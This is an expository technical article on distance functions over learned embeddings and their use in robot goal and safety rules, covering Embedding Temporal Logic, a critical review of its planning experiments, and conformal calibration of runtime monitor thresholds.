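# Distance functions on learned embeddings and their use in safety and goal specifications

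## Embeddings, distance functions and thresholds

An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained neural network produces from an observation such as a photograph or a sentence. The network is called an encoder, the list is called a vector, and the set of all vectors the encoder could produce is called its embedding space. Training arranges this space so that observations with similar content tend to receive nearby vectors. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (Lopez Fune, 2026) gives an example in which a sentence about a cat asleep on a sofa lands close to one about a dog resting on a couch, and a sentence about a falling stock market lands far from both. The text encoder BERT produces vectors of 768 numbers, typical OpenAI embedding models produce 1,536, and Google's Gemini embeddings have up to 3,072.

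Search engines and recommender systems have relied on closeness between embeddings for years. More recently, engineers have begun to use it to specify what a machine should do, such as come close to the embedding of a goal or keep away from the embedding of a failure. Whether closeness is adequate for this purpose depends partly on the encoder and partly on the formula for the distance.

### Why write a rule as a distance

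A conventional safety rule for a robot refers to quantities with names and units. "Stay at least one metre from the obstacle" sets a minimum distance between two positions, and software that knows both positions can check it many times a second. A robot that sees only through a camera has only pixels. *Pretrained Embeddings as a Behavior Specification Mechanism* (Kapoor, Hammer and colleagues, 2025) describes a rescue robot that must find a victim while avoiding areas with fire. Nobody knows beforehand where the fire is, and it moves. A rule over pixels would need a formula that is true for every image of a fire and false for every other image. According to the paper, even a table is "difficult, if not impossible" to encode this way.

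The usual remedy is a separate detector for each concept. In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object that every detector has its own calibration errors and works only in its own domain. The list of concepts also keeps growing. An engineer who has a detector for "the gripper is holding an object" may need another one to write a rule about dropping it.

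The alternative is to supply a picture. The engineer provides an image of a burning room, and the encoder turns it into a target embedding t. If z is the embedding of the current camera frame, the safety rule becomes

d(z, t) > ε

where d is a distance function and ε is a threshold. For a goal the inequality runs the other way, d(z, t) ≤ ε. A true-or-false condition of this form is an embedding predicate, which Kapoor and colleagues combine with operators such as "always" and "eventually" in a formal logic. An engineer with several pictures of fire can use the distance to the nearest of them.

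The approach takes little work because it can use existing general-purpose encoders, such as CLIP and DINOv2, which were not trained on the robot's task. OpenAI trained CLIP on images and text together, using the cosine similarity between their embeddings, so a written phrase can also serve as a target. Meta trained DINOv2 on images without labels. DINOv2 divides an image into small square patches and gives each patch its own vector, so an image can be represented by a set of vectors as well as by a single one.

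A monitor needs only the current camera frame, but a planner has to compare future frames. It predicts their embeddings with a world model, a learned model that takes recent embeddings and an action and predicts the next embedding. In the planner that Kapoor and colleagues built in 2025, the encoder embeds the current frame. The planner samples many candidate sequences of actions, and the world model predicts a sequence of embeddings for each one. The planner scores every candidate by the distances from its predicted embeddings to the targets, carries out the first action of the best one, takes a new picture and repeats the process. A world model can also include a decoder that turns predicted embeddings back into images, but the planner does not need one. It does all its scoring in the embedding space, so the distance function in effect defines the task.

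### The standard distance functions

Let a and b be two vectors whose coordinates are aᵢ and bᵢ. The L1 distance adds up the absolute differences:

L1(a, b) = Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

The L2 or Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between the two points:

L2(a, b) = √( Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² )

L2 distance squares the differences before adding them, so one large difference counts for more than many small ones with the same total. L1 distance is less sensitive to a single outlying coordinate.

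Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the sum of the products aᵢbᵢ, and ‖a‖ is the length of a, its L2 distance from the origin. Cosine similarity runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. Since a larger value means the vectors are closer in direction, engineers who want a distance usually use 1 − cos(a, b), the cosine distance.

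The Mahalanobis distance is an L2 distance that takes account of how the data vary:

M(a, b) = √( (a − b)ᵀ S⁻¹ (a − b) )

S is the covariance matrix of a reference set of embeddings. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the coordinates, and its other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together. When S is the identity matrix, M and L2 are the same.

Chamfer distance compares two sets of vectors, A and B, for instance the patch embeddings of two images. For every vector in A, find the nearest vector in B and square the L2 distance to it. Do the same from B to A, and add everything up:

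C(A, B) = Σ(a in A) min(b in B) ‖a − b‖² + Σ(b in B) min(a in A) ‖a − b‖²

Some papers keep only the first sum. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality* (Lakshman, Munyampirwa and colleagues, 2025) defines Chamfer distance in this one-sided form and shows why the minimum matters. It builds sets in which every vector v comes with its opposite, −v. A query whose cosine similarity to v is c has cosine distance 1 − c from v and 1 + c from −v. These distances average to 1 whatever c is, so the average carries no information about the query, while the minimum still depends on it. Similarly, when a rule uses several reference pictures, averaging the distances to them can hide a close match with one.

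In mathematics, a metric is a distance function that satisfies three axioms. The distance is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the two points are identical. It is symmetric, meaning the distance from a to b is the same as from b to a. It also obeys the triangle inequality, d(a, c) ≤ d(a, b) + d(b, c), so a detour through b is never shorter than the direct route.

L1 and L2 satisfy all three, and so does Mahalanobis distance provided that S has an inverse. Cosine distance fails twice. Two vectors of different length that point the same way have distance zero, although they are not identical. Three unit vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees break the triangle inequality, because each 45-degree step costs about 0.29 and the direct distance is 1. Two-sided Chamfer distance breaks it too. For the one-element sets {0}, {1} and {2} on a line, each step costs 2 and the direct distance is 8. Dropping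 the squares does not cure this: the sets {0, 1}, {0, 10} and {10} then give steps of 10 and 10 against a direct distance of 28. The one-sided form is not even symmetric, and it is zero whenever B contains all of A. (Kapoor and colleagues call Chamfer distance a quasi-metric because it fails the triangle inequality. In standard usage a quasi-metric keeps that inequality and gives up symmetry.)

Suppose that one camera frame is at L2 distance 5 from the fire target and the next frame is within 1 of the first. By the triangle inequality, the next frame is at least 4 from the target, so a monitor with a threshold of 3 can rule out a match without computing that distance. This shortcut is unreliable with cosine distance, which can violate the triangle inequality.

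### A case where two distances disagree

Suppose the target is (1, 0). The observation P = (3, 0) points in the same direction as the target but is three times as long. The observation Q = (0.8, 0.6) has the target's length and points about 37 degrees away from it.

| Observation | L1 to target | L2 to target | Cosine similarity to target | L2 after rescaling to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P = (3, 0) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
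| Q = (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | about 0.63 | 0.8 | about 0.63 |

Q is nearer to the target under L2 distance, but P is nearer under cosine similarity, with a perfect score of 1. Of the two, a rule that accepts observations within an L2 distance of 1 accepts only Q, while a rule that requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 accepts only P. If the target is a picture of a fire and a match triggers an alarm, the two rules trigger it on different frames.

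The disagreement comes entirely from length, and it disappears when every vector has length 1. Expanding the square gives

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2 (a · b)

For unit vectors the first two terms are both 1 and a · b is the cosine, so

‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2 cos(a, b)

The squared distance falls as the cosine rises, so the two measures rank any set of unit vectors in the same order. For Q, the formula gives a squared distance of 2 − 1.6 = 0.4, so the distance is about 0.63. Thresholds can also be converted. A cosine of at least 0.9 is equivalent to an L2 distance of at most √0.2, or about 0.45.

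Many engineers therefore rescale all embeddings to unit length and stop worrying about the choice of distance function. But rescaling discards the lengths. Lopez Fune mentions that length may reflect word frequency and model-specific scaling, which an engineer would gladly lose. In another encoder, length might carry information that the rule needs. Rescaling also doesn't fix a space in which training has left the scale of the separate coordinates arbitrary, as can happen in matrix factorization.

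### When one coordinate dominates

L2 distance gives a difference of 1 the same weight in every coordinate, regardless of the coordinate's usual range. For example, an embedding might have two coordinates, one that tracks the brightness of the scene and has a standard deviation of 10, and one that tracks whether a gripper holds an object and has a standard deviation of 1. (Real embedding coordinates seldom have such clear meanings.) For two scenes picked at random, the expected squared difference is twice the variance, which is 200 for brightness and 2 for the gripper. Brightness therefore accounts for 99 percent of the expected squared L2 distance, so a rule meant to be about gripping would depend mostly on lighting.

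Mahalanobis distance divides each difference by the spread of its coordinate. Suppose the target is at (0, 0), and the spreads are 10 for brightness and 1 for the gripper reading. A scene with an ordinary change of brightness is at (10, 0), and a scene with a very unusual gripper reading is at (0, 4). The scene with the wrong gripper state is nearer to the target in L2 distance (4 versus 10) but farther in Mahalanobis distance (4 versus 1).

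The inverse covariance also accounts for correlations between coordinates. Suppose two coordinates each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The differences (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same L2 length, about 1.41, but their Mahalanobis lengths are about 1.03 and 4.47 because the data vary much more along the first direction than along the second.

Mahalanobis distance requires an estimate of the covariance matrix. For an embedding with 768 coordinates, that matrix has 295,296 distinct entries, and if the reference set has no more examples than coordinates, the matrix has no inverse until the engineer adds a correction. The choice of reference set also changes the distance. A more basic problem is that Mahalanobis distance shrinks differences along high-variance directions, which may still be relevant. If the hazard itself is what varies most across the reference images, these are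 the differences that a safety rule should detect.

### Concentration of distances in high dimensions

Intuitions about distance from two or three dimensions can fail badly in hundreds. *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?* (Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, 1999) considers a query point and a fixed number of data points, all drawn at random. DMIN is the distance from the query to its nearest data point, and DMAX is the distance to the farthest. Suppose that the variance of the distance, divided by the square of its mean, goes to zero as the number of dimensions grows. Then the data points all become almost equally distant from the query, in the sense that for any margin δ > 0, the probability that DMAX ≤ (1 + δ) DMIN goes to 1.

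Lopez Fune gives a short derivation for the simplest case, in which the squared differences between coordinates are independent and share a mean μ and a variance σ². Their sum grows in proportion to m, so the typical L2 distance grows like √(mμ). The standard deviation of the distance, however, settles at about σ/(2√μ) and stops growing. The ratio of the two is

σ / (2μ√m)

which shrinks as the dimension rises. For independent standard normal coordinates and m = 768, the mean distance is about 39.2 and the standard deviation about 1. Cosine similarity concentrates as well: for independent vectors centred on the origin it gathers around zero, with fluctuations of order 1/√m, or about 0.04 here.

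The effect is already large at 20 dimensions. When Beyer and colleagues simulated a million uniformly distributed points, the farthest point was on the order of ten million times as far from the query as the nearest in one dimension, but only four times as far in 20 dimensions. Correlation between the coordinates did not necessarily weaken the effect, since a data set in which every pair of coordinates was correlated behaved almost the same as the one with independent coordinates.

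When distances are concentrated, a small change in the threshold or in the distances can greatly change how many scenes count as close. In the normal example, suppose that unrelated scenes lie at a mean distance of 39.2 from the target, with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 37 accepts between 1 and 2 percent of them, and a threshold of 41 accepts about 96 percent. If the threshold stays at 37 but distances fall by a tenth, which a new camera or different lighting might cause, the rule also accepts nearly all unrelated scenes.

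Real embeddings are not random vectors, though, and Beyer and colleagues identified two situations in which nearest neighbours remain meaningful. The first is data with few underlying degrees of freedom. When the team generated points on a two-dimensional plane inside a space of up to 100 dimensions, the contrast between the nearest and farthest distances stayed at its two-dimensional level. The second is clustered data with a query that falls inside one of the clusters, because the points of that cluster are then clearly nearer than all the others.

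Trained encoders seem to benefit from both low intrinsic dimension and dependence between coordinates. Bruch's *Foundations of Vector Retrieval* (2024) emphasizes that high-dimensional data in practice lie on or near a surface of much lower dimension, and *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search* (2012) finds that distances concentrate more slowly when the coordinates are not independent. Lakshman and colleagues collect measurements of intrinsic dimension, which range from 12 to 19 for popular image embeddings with 128 to 512 coordinates and from 20 to 60 for transformer models during training. They also cite a 2009 theorem by Durrant and Kabán, a converse to the 1999 result, which shows that the contrast between the nearest and farthest points does not vanish if the ratio of the distances' variance to their squared mean does not go to zero and the database is large enough.

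Lakshman and colleagues acknowledge that low intrinsic dimension is not a full explanation. They ran two common search algorithms on a million vectors and found that 32 dimensions of unstructured noise were enough to harm the results, which is within the range of intrinsic dimensions measured for real embeddings. The algorithms stayed accurate as the dimension rose when the vectors were drawn from five clusters. They also measured real embeddings from ColBERT, a text encoder, on five document collections. For the query with the least contrast in each collection, the farthest vector was between 1.9 and 2.6 times as far away as the nearest.

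So concentration is no reason to reject embedding distances outright, but it is a worry for safety rules when a query falls outside every cluster. Beyer and colleagues note that the choice of nearest cluster then suffers from the same loss of contrast. A robot most needs its safety rule to work in scenes unlike anything in the encoder's training data, and those scenes may fall outside every cluster.

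### Three tests for a meaningful distance

When the coordinates are positions, a distance of 1 can mean one metre. Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ask what an embedding distance of 0.1 between two images means, and they have no general answer. A smaller distance means the images are more similar, but it is unclear in what way. They treat the threshold as the boundary of a concept, where a scene stops counting as "goal reached" or starts counting as "fire". A distance has to pass three tests before such a boundary is trustworthy.

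A distance function is relevant to a rule only if nearer embeddings are more alike in the respect that the rule names. For a rule about dangerous fires, a photograph of a living room with the sofa alight should be nearer to one of a burning warehouse than to one of the same room with a fire in the grate, even though the two living-room photographs share nearly everything else. An encoder that places the two living rooms together may be excellent for finding pictures of living rooms but useless for this rule. Kapoor and colleagues concede that geometric closeness need not match the distinctions a rule requires, and they advise choosing the distance to fit the encoder's training: cosine for encoders trained by contrasting matching and non-matching pairs, and L2 for those trained to reconstruct their input. The advice is sensible, but it fits the distance to what the encoder learned, which may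 still not be what the rule is about.

A single threshold must separate the cases that satisfy the condition from those that violate it. A distance function can rank the scenes in each setting correctly and still fail this requirement. Suppose the condition is "the gripper holds the cup". In a kitchen, the distance to the target is 0.2 when the condition is true and 0.4 when it is false. In a workshop, the distances are 0.5 and 0.7. Any threshold that accepts the true case in the workshop also accepts the false case in the kitchen. With real data the two groups usually overlap, and the engineer has to decide which error is worse. For a fire rule, a missed fire is worse than a false alarm, which is a reason to choose a threshold that flags more scenes.

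Relevance and separation must transfer to new scenes and still hold when a planner optimizes the distance. Engineers choose a threshold from labeled examples, and statistical guarantees for that threshold require later cases to resemble those examples. The guarantee in the 2026 paper by Kapoor and colleagues assumes that calibration runs and future runs are exchangeable, which fails if the future runs take place in a new building. Exchangeable means roughly that the runs come from the same source and their order carries no information.

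A planner also makes the threshold less reliable, even in the old building, because it searches for the case that scores best instead of drawing cases at random. Suppose it considers 1,000 plans that would all miss the goal, each ending at distance 1.0 from it. Suppose also that the world model's predictions of that distance have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. With a threshold of 0.75, a plan picked at random would look successful about 6 times in 1,000, but the plan with the smallest predicted distance would look successful more than 99 times in 100. An avoidance rule has the same weakness, because the planner can increase the distance to the picture of the fire by pointing the camera at a blank wall.

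## Embedding Temporal Logic: four distance functions tried in robot planning

An embedding predicate describes a single moment, but most rules for a robot concern what happens over time. The rescue robot has to find the victim at some point and stay out of the fire for the whole search. In March 2025, Kapoor, Hammer and colleagues proposed Embedding Temporal Logic (ETL), a formal language for such rules. They ran robot planners on ETL rules with different distance functions to see how much the choice matters.

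### From single predicates to rules about time

ETL takes its grammar from linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 to reason about computer programs. Engineers use related logics for robots, with conditions on physical quantities such as position, speed or force, which ETL replaces with embedding predicates. In the version that Kapoor and colleagues published in 2026, a predicate consists of a set of target embeddings, a distance function, a threshold, a comparison sign and a rule for combining distances to several targets. For a goal, taking the minimum distance requires a match with at least one target picture, and taking the maximum requires a match with all of them.

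Formulas apply to a trace, the sequence of embeddings z₀, z₁, z₂ and so on that the encoder produces as the robot moves. The basic operator for time is "until". The formula A U B, read "A until B", is true at a given step if B holds at that step or some later one, and A holds at every step before then. Two more operators follow from it:

- F A, "eventually A", means that A holds now or at some later step. It is shorthand for "true until A".
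- G A, "always A", means that A holds now and at every later step. It is shorthand for "not eventually not A".

With these operators, the rule for the rescue robot becomes a reach-and-avoid formula:

F( d(z, z_victim) ≤ ε_v ) ∧ G( d(z, z_fire) > ε_f )

The symbol ∧ means "and". A slightly different rule, "no fire until victim", would let the robot enter the fire once it had found the victim. Nesting the operators fixes an order. F(A ∧ F B) requires the robot to reach A, and to reach B at the same step or later, while F A ∧ F B allows either order.

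### The satisfaction score

A planner can't tell from a true-or-false verdict which plan came closest when every candidate fails, so ETL also assigns each formula a number, the satisfaction score. (The 2026 paper uses the older term, robustness.) The score is positive when the formula is true and negative when it is false. It is ε − d for a predicate that requires closeness and d − ε for one that requires separation. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two scores, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest score over time, and "eventually" takes the largest.

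In Kapoor and colleagues' example with a robot arm, the target pictures show an object that the gripper has not grasped, and the threshold is 0.409.

| Frame | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest target | 0.327 | 0.374 | 0.403 | 0.427 |
| Score (threshold minus distance) | 0.082 | 0.035 | 0.006 | −0.018 |

"Always not grasped" has the smallest of these scores, −0.018, so it evaluates to false. (The paper gives −0.019, presumably because of rounding.) This is correct, since the gripper holds the object in frame 15. "Eventually not grasped" has the largest score, 0.082, so it evaluates to true.

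An invented hazard, added to the same four frames, has distances of 0.90, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.70 and a threshold of 0.45. "Always avoid the hazard" scores 0.05, from the third frame. The combined rule "eventually reach the original target and always avoid the hazard" scores the smaller of 0.082 and 0.05, which is 0.05.

With L1 or L2 distance, but not cosine distance, the score is also a margin of error. By the triangle inequality, moving an embedding by some amount changes its distance to any target by at most that amount, and taking minima and maxima cannot enlarge the change. With a score of 0.05, therefore, the verdict stays the same as long as the error in every embedding is smaller than 0.05.

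The scoring rule for "and" compares the margin from the hazard with the margin from the goal as though they were in the same unit. This affects which plan a planner prefers, though not whether the combined condition is true. In the example, a planner would try to gain distance from the hazard first, even if 0.05 from the hazard picture corresponded to a whole room and 0.082 from the goal picture to a small turn of the camera.

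### Do similar scenes get nearby embeddings?

The proposal depends on pretrained encoders already giving similar scenes nearby vectors, which Kapoor and colleagues call the key insight. In 2025 they illustrated this claim with eight images from Habitat, a photorealistic simulator of indoor spaces. They encoded the images, measured the distance between every pair using L1, L2, cosine and Chamfer distance, and drew a heatmap for each measure, with colour showing how far apart two images are. They concluded that L2 distance separated the scenes most finely. Under cosine similarity, views that differed by a slight change of perspective looked almost the same.

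Part of this contrast may come from the formulas alone. For two unit vectors 6 degrees apart, the L2 distance is about 0.105 and the cosine distance is about 0.0055. At 60 degrees, the distances are 1 and 0.5. Reducing the angle from 60 to 6 degrees therefore divides the L2 distance by about 10 and the cosine distance by about 90. On a heatmap, the cosine values for similar views would all have nearly the same colour. Yet both distances rank unit vectors in the same order, and a planner that compares plans by their distance to a single target uses only that order. A flat heatmap is therefore weak evidence that cosine distance would guide such a planner badly. The choice of distance could matter if the embeddings varied in length, or if the rule combined several distances.

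The team also compared pictures with written phrases, using OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. In a series of 16 images, the phrase "fireplace and coffee table" had a high cosine similarity to images 0 to 7. The similarity fell progressively over images 8 to 15, where those objects were out of view. A phrase about hardwood floors and white walls showed the reverse pattern. The ranking followed what the phrases named, which is a good sign for relevance. The test doesn't show whether one threshold would separate rooms with a fireplace from rooms without one, particularly in other buildings. Neighbouring views of one scene also share walls, furniture and lighting, so an encoder could place them together without representing the feature that a rule is about.

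### The planning experiment

Kapoor, Hammer and colleagues tested ETL on indoor navigation and on moving granules with a robot arm. For navigation, they adapted the world model from *PACT* (Bonatti, Vemprala and colleagues, 2022), a transformer that learns from recorded data to predict a robot's successive states and actions. They replaced its image encoder with a vision transformer and trained the model on 10,000 expert routes through Habitat. Their planner sampled action sequences at random, with a horizon of 15 steps.

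The navigation rules required the robot to visit one room, either of two rooms, or two rooms in order. The last rule uses the nested form F(A ∧ F B). A picture specified each room.

For manipulation, the team used DINO-WM, a world model that predicts DINOv2 patch embeddings. They trained it on 2,000 recorded traces of granules moving on a flat surface, and planned 10 steps ahead. One rule was to reach a target arrangement shown in a picture, another was to avoid eight arrangements, and the last combined the two.

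The navigation results below are satisfaction scores, so higher is better and a negative number means failure. The manipulation results are Chamfer distances between the final arrangement and the goal, so lower is better.

| Rule | L1 planner | L2 planner | Cosine planner | Chamfer planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation: visit a room | 0.0031 | 0.0008 | 0.0021 | – |
| Navigation: visit either room | 0.0005 | 0.0035 | −0.0046 | – |
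| Navigation: visit two rooms in order | −0.0336 | 0.0001 | −0.0274 | – |
| Manipulation: reach an arrangement | 1.04 | 0.99 | – | 1.32 |
| Manipulation: avoid eight arrangements | 0.93 | 0.99 | – | 1.32 |
| Manipulation: reach one, avoid eight | 0.82 | 0.98 | – | 1.32 |

In navigation, only L2 distance kept a positive score on the two-room sequence. According to the paper, the robot completed the first phase with L1 and cosine distance but did not reach the other room. (The paper gives the L1 score as −0.0036 in the text but −0.0336 in the table.) In manipulation, the robot ended nearest the goal on the combined rule when it used L1. L1 and L2 each gave the best result in three of the six table rows, so the experiment does not identify a best distance even by its own measures.

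### How much the navigation scores show

The team computed every navigation score with L2 distance, whichever distance the planner had used. Their reasons were that PACT's training minimized an L2 loss and that L2 had separated the heatmap images most finely. But this choice favours the L2 planner, which was optimizing the same quantity that the team later measured. A cosine planner might find a view whose embedding points in nearly the same direction as the target embedding but has a different length. That view would succeed by cosine distance but could fail the L2 test. An independent test would compare the robot's position with the room's location, both of which are available in a simulator.

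Despite this advantage, the L2 planner had the lowest score on the simplest rule. The team's example cost function, max(0, −score), may explain this. It is zero for every plan that satisfies the rule, so it does not distinguish a score of 0.0031 from one of 0.0008. If the planner used this cost, the size of a positive score depends mostly on which satisfying plan it happened to pick. If it instead selected the plan with the highest score, L2's low score must come from random sampling or errors in the world model. In either case, the positive scores cannot be used to rank the distances.

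The scores for the "either room" rule raise a similar doubt. A route that satisfies "visit this room" also satisfies "visit this room or that one", and because "or" takes the larger score, the route must score at least as high on the second rule. Yet the L1 planner scored 0.0031 on the first rule and 0.0005 on the second, and the cosine planner scored 0.0021 and −0.0046. The paper suggests that cosine distance gave too little feedback because it measures only the general direction of a vector. The tasks may also have differed in difficulty, since the paper's illustrations show the rules in different scenes, or the search may have varied randomly.

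The two-room result is stronger evidence because the L2 score exceeds the others by about 0.03, roughly ten times the differences on the simpler rules, and agrees with the paper's account of where the robot went. But L2 passed by only 0.0001, so an error just above that size in a single embedding could turn the success into a failure. The table has one number for each combination of rule and distance, with no standard deviation, success rate or count of repeated runs. Because the planner samples its actions at random, a single result cannot show how often L2 would succeed and the others would fail.

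### Problems with the avoidance test

In the manipulation tests, the L1 planner surprisingly ended nearer the goal when the team gave it only pictures of arrangements to avoid (0.93) than when they gave it only the goal (1.04). It ended nearest when it had both (0.82). According to the authors, the pictures to avoid ruled out scattered granules, so the planner gathered them into a group, as the goal also required. That is plausible for these eight pictures, but the L2 planner barely improved with the same pictures.

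There is also an error in the formula for avoidance as the authors print it with the results. For each picture to avoid, it requires

G( d(z, z_avoid) + ε > 0 )

A distance is never negative, so with a positive threshold this condition is true of every state. For example, if the threshold is 0.3 and an arrangement is identical to the forbidden one, the distance is 0, and the rule counts the arrangement as safe because 0 + 0.3 is greater than 0. The authors' earlier example of an avoidance rule does not have this problem. Kapoor and colleagues (2026) define the score as distance minus threshold, which gives −0.3 here and correctly marks a violation.

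The plus sign may be only a misprint. If the code had it too, its effect depends on how the planner chose plans. Under the example cost function, every plan would satisfy the avoidance rule at a cost of zero, so the pictures would not guide the planner. If the planner instead chose the plan with the highest score, and all eight thresholds were equal, the wrong sign would add the same constant to every plan's avoidance score and leave their order unchanged. The combined rule would still usually ignore avoidance, because "and" takes the smaller of the two scores and the inflated avoidance score would seldom be the smaller. The nearly constant L2 and Chamfer results would fit an avoidance rule that had no effect, but the L1 results would not, unless they reflect variation between runs.

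These numbers measure how close the final arrangement was to the goal, so even with the correct formula they could not show that the planner avoided anything. The outcome that matters for a safety rule is how often, or for how long, the granules came near a forbidden arrangement, and the team did not report it.

The Chamfer planner ended at 1.32 under all three rules. According to the authors, planning with Chamfer distance barely reduced the distance from the starting arrangement to the goal. The planner could do poorly even though success was also measured by a Chamfer distance, because it applied the formula to patch embeddings, while the team measured success on the observed arrangement.

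Chamfer distance may change so little when granules move because it lets any patch match any other, wherever the two are in the image. For example, one four-patch image might have granules only in the leftmost patch, and another only in the rightmost. If all empty patches have the same embedding and all granule patches have the same embedding, the Chamfer distance between the images is zero. L1 and L2 compare patches in corresponding positions, so both are greater than zero. Real patch embeddings contain some information about position and surroundings, which would weaken the effect. The paper does not test this explanation.

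### Should the distance match the encoder's training?

The choice of L2 for scoring PACT follows the same reasoning as later advice from Kapoor and colleagues, who recommend cosine distance for contrastive encoders and L2 for encoders trained by reconstruction. They say they study this choice empirically, but their evaluation does not compare distances. For recordings of real robots, they depart from their advice and apply cosine distance to the output of a variational autoencoder, a network that learns by compressing and reconstructing images.

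Molin, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *World Modeling through Spectral Alignment*. They planned with both squared error and cosine distance on two world models, one trained to minimize squared prediction error and the other to maximize cosine similarity. Across three training seeds and three checkpoints per seed, the choice of distance made little difference, and what the encoder had learned mattered far more. The cosine-trained model, SpecWM, also learned to give similar embeddings to frames close together in a recording. Its planning success rates on three simulated manipulation benchmarks were 68, 77 and 51 percent, compared with 52, 49 and 29 percent for the squared-error model.

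The test covers only models whose embeddings have nearly equal length. SpecWM rescales every embedding to the same length, so L2 and cosine distance can disagree about a plan only if the predicted embeddings differ in length. The squared-error model pushes its embeddings towards a normal distribution with equal spread in all directions, and in 192 dimensions the lengths of such vectors vary by only about 5 percent. The two distances therefore rank the candidates in nearly the same order, which leads to similar plans. The choice of distance could matter more for embeddings whose lengths vary widely.

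Results in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) complicate the other half of the advice, which would suggest that L2 distance suits MAE, a masked autoencoder that learns to reconstruct hidden parts of an image. The paper tested planning with squared L2 distance on features from MAE and from DINO, which learns from images without labels. Planning worked substantially better with DINO, even though the evaluation loss with DINO was about a hundred times larger. (Losses in different embedding spaces are hard to compare, since multiplying every coordinate by ten multiplies a squared error by a hundred.) The result does not refute the advice, because cosine distance might have done worse still on MAE, but it does show that a distance can fit an encoder's training objective and be a poor guide for planning. The paper's explanation is that the planner will rank its candidates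 wrongly unless L2 distances reflect the differences in state that matter for the task. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) says that planning with L2 assumes a shorter distance to the goal embedding "reflects progress toward the goal in the environment."

To give a number such as 0.1 a meaning, Kapoor, Hammer and colleagues proposed in 2025 to collect pairs of images with known physical distances or human judgments of similarity, and to calibrate or fine-tune the embedding distance against them. They also suggested decoding the embeddings of a failed plan into images so that an engineer could see what went wrong. In their own results, the L1 planner missed its two-room goal by 0.0336, but nobody can tell from that number alone how far from the goal the robot stopped.

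## Runtime monitors: calibrating how close counts as close

An engineer can start to interpret a distance of 0.0336 only after many such distances have been compared with what the robot was actually doing. Kapoor and colleagues made this comparison in May 2026, in their second paper on ETL, which is about monitoring rather than planning. A runtime monitor is a program that checks a rule at every time step while a system runs and raises an alert when the system breaks the rule. It doesn't choose the robot's actions. It only decides whether each condition holds, using a threshold the engineer sets.

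### What counts as a correct monitor

The target pictures can be single images, frames from a demonstration, or both. In the paper's main example, the monitor uses the L2 distance to the nearest target picture. Adding a picture never increases that distance, so with a fixed threshold it can cause new false detections but no new missed ones.

Kapoor and colleagues call a monitor semantically correct if its verdict matches that of a ground-truth monitor, which reads the true state, at every step of every possible run. No camera-based monitor can meet this standard when two different states produce the same picture, as can happen when the robot's arm hides the object. The experiments therefore measure how closely the two monitors match, using precision, recall, F1 and agreement, which is the share of frames where their verdicts agree.

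Each verdict covers only the run so far. "Eventually reach A" is false until the robot reaches A, so a negative verdict may only mean "not yet". "Always avoid C" becomes false at the first detection of C and stays false for the rest of the run, even if that detection was mistaken.

### The threshold with the best F1

One way to set the threshold is to label every frame in a set of calibration runs, try each observed distance as a threshold, and keep the one with the highest F1:

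F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of true detections, FP the number of false ones and FN the number of misses. Suppose five frames have distances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and the condition is true in the frames at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. A threshold of 0.2 gives no false detections and one miss, for an F1 of 0.80. A threshold of 0.4 gives one false detection and no misses, for an F1 of 0.86. The other three candidate thresholds have lower F1 scores, so the procedure picks 0.4.

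F1 ignores the frames in which the monitor correctly raises no alarm, which is useful when the event is rare. But it weights false positives and false negatives equally, so an engineer who considers a missed fire much worse than a false alarm can't make it count for more. The procedure also gives no guarantee about new runs.

### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

For safety-critical monitoring, Kapoor and colleagues propose a threshold based on conformal prediction. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), this statistical technique needs no assumptions about the model and only minimal ones about the data. Here it works as follows, for n calibration runs and an error level α chosen by the engineer:

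1. In each calibration run, take the frames in which the condition is true and record the largest distance among them. This is the run's score. If the condition is true in three frames, at distances of 0.21, 0.34 and 0.28, the score is 0.34, and any lower threshold would miss at least one of those frames.
2. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and set the threshold ε to the score with rank k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
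3. Consider the score of a new run, which nobody has seen yet. If the new run and the calibration runs are exchangeable, every ordering of the n + 1 scores is equally likely. The new score is therefore equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n + 1. Leaving ties aside, it is at or below the k-th calibration score with probability k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α.
4. The new score is at or below ε exactly when every frame in which the condition is true lies within ε. So with probability at least 1 − α, the monitor detects all of those frames in the new run.

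With 40 calibration runs and an error level of 10 percent, (1 − α)(n + 1) is 0.9 × 41 = 36.9, so the threshold is the 37th smallest score. The probability of a run without a miss is then 37/41, or 90.2 percent. The 36th score would give only 87.8 percent.

With eight runs, the formula's threshold is the ninth smallest score, which does not exist. Even the largest of the eight scores would cover a new run with a probability of only 8/9, or 88.9 percent. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) sets the threshold to infinity in such cases, which here would make the monitor fire on every frame. A 10 percent error level requires at least nine runs, and with nine the threshold is the largest score.

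According to *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), the lowest error level that n runs can support is 1/(n + 1), so an error level of 1 percent takes 99 runs. If the condition is a hazard, the robot must meet it in all 99, because a run in which the condition is never true has no score. That is hard to do with a real robot and a real fire. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) combined conformal prediction with a simulator to tune warning systems for drivers and for robotic grasping.

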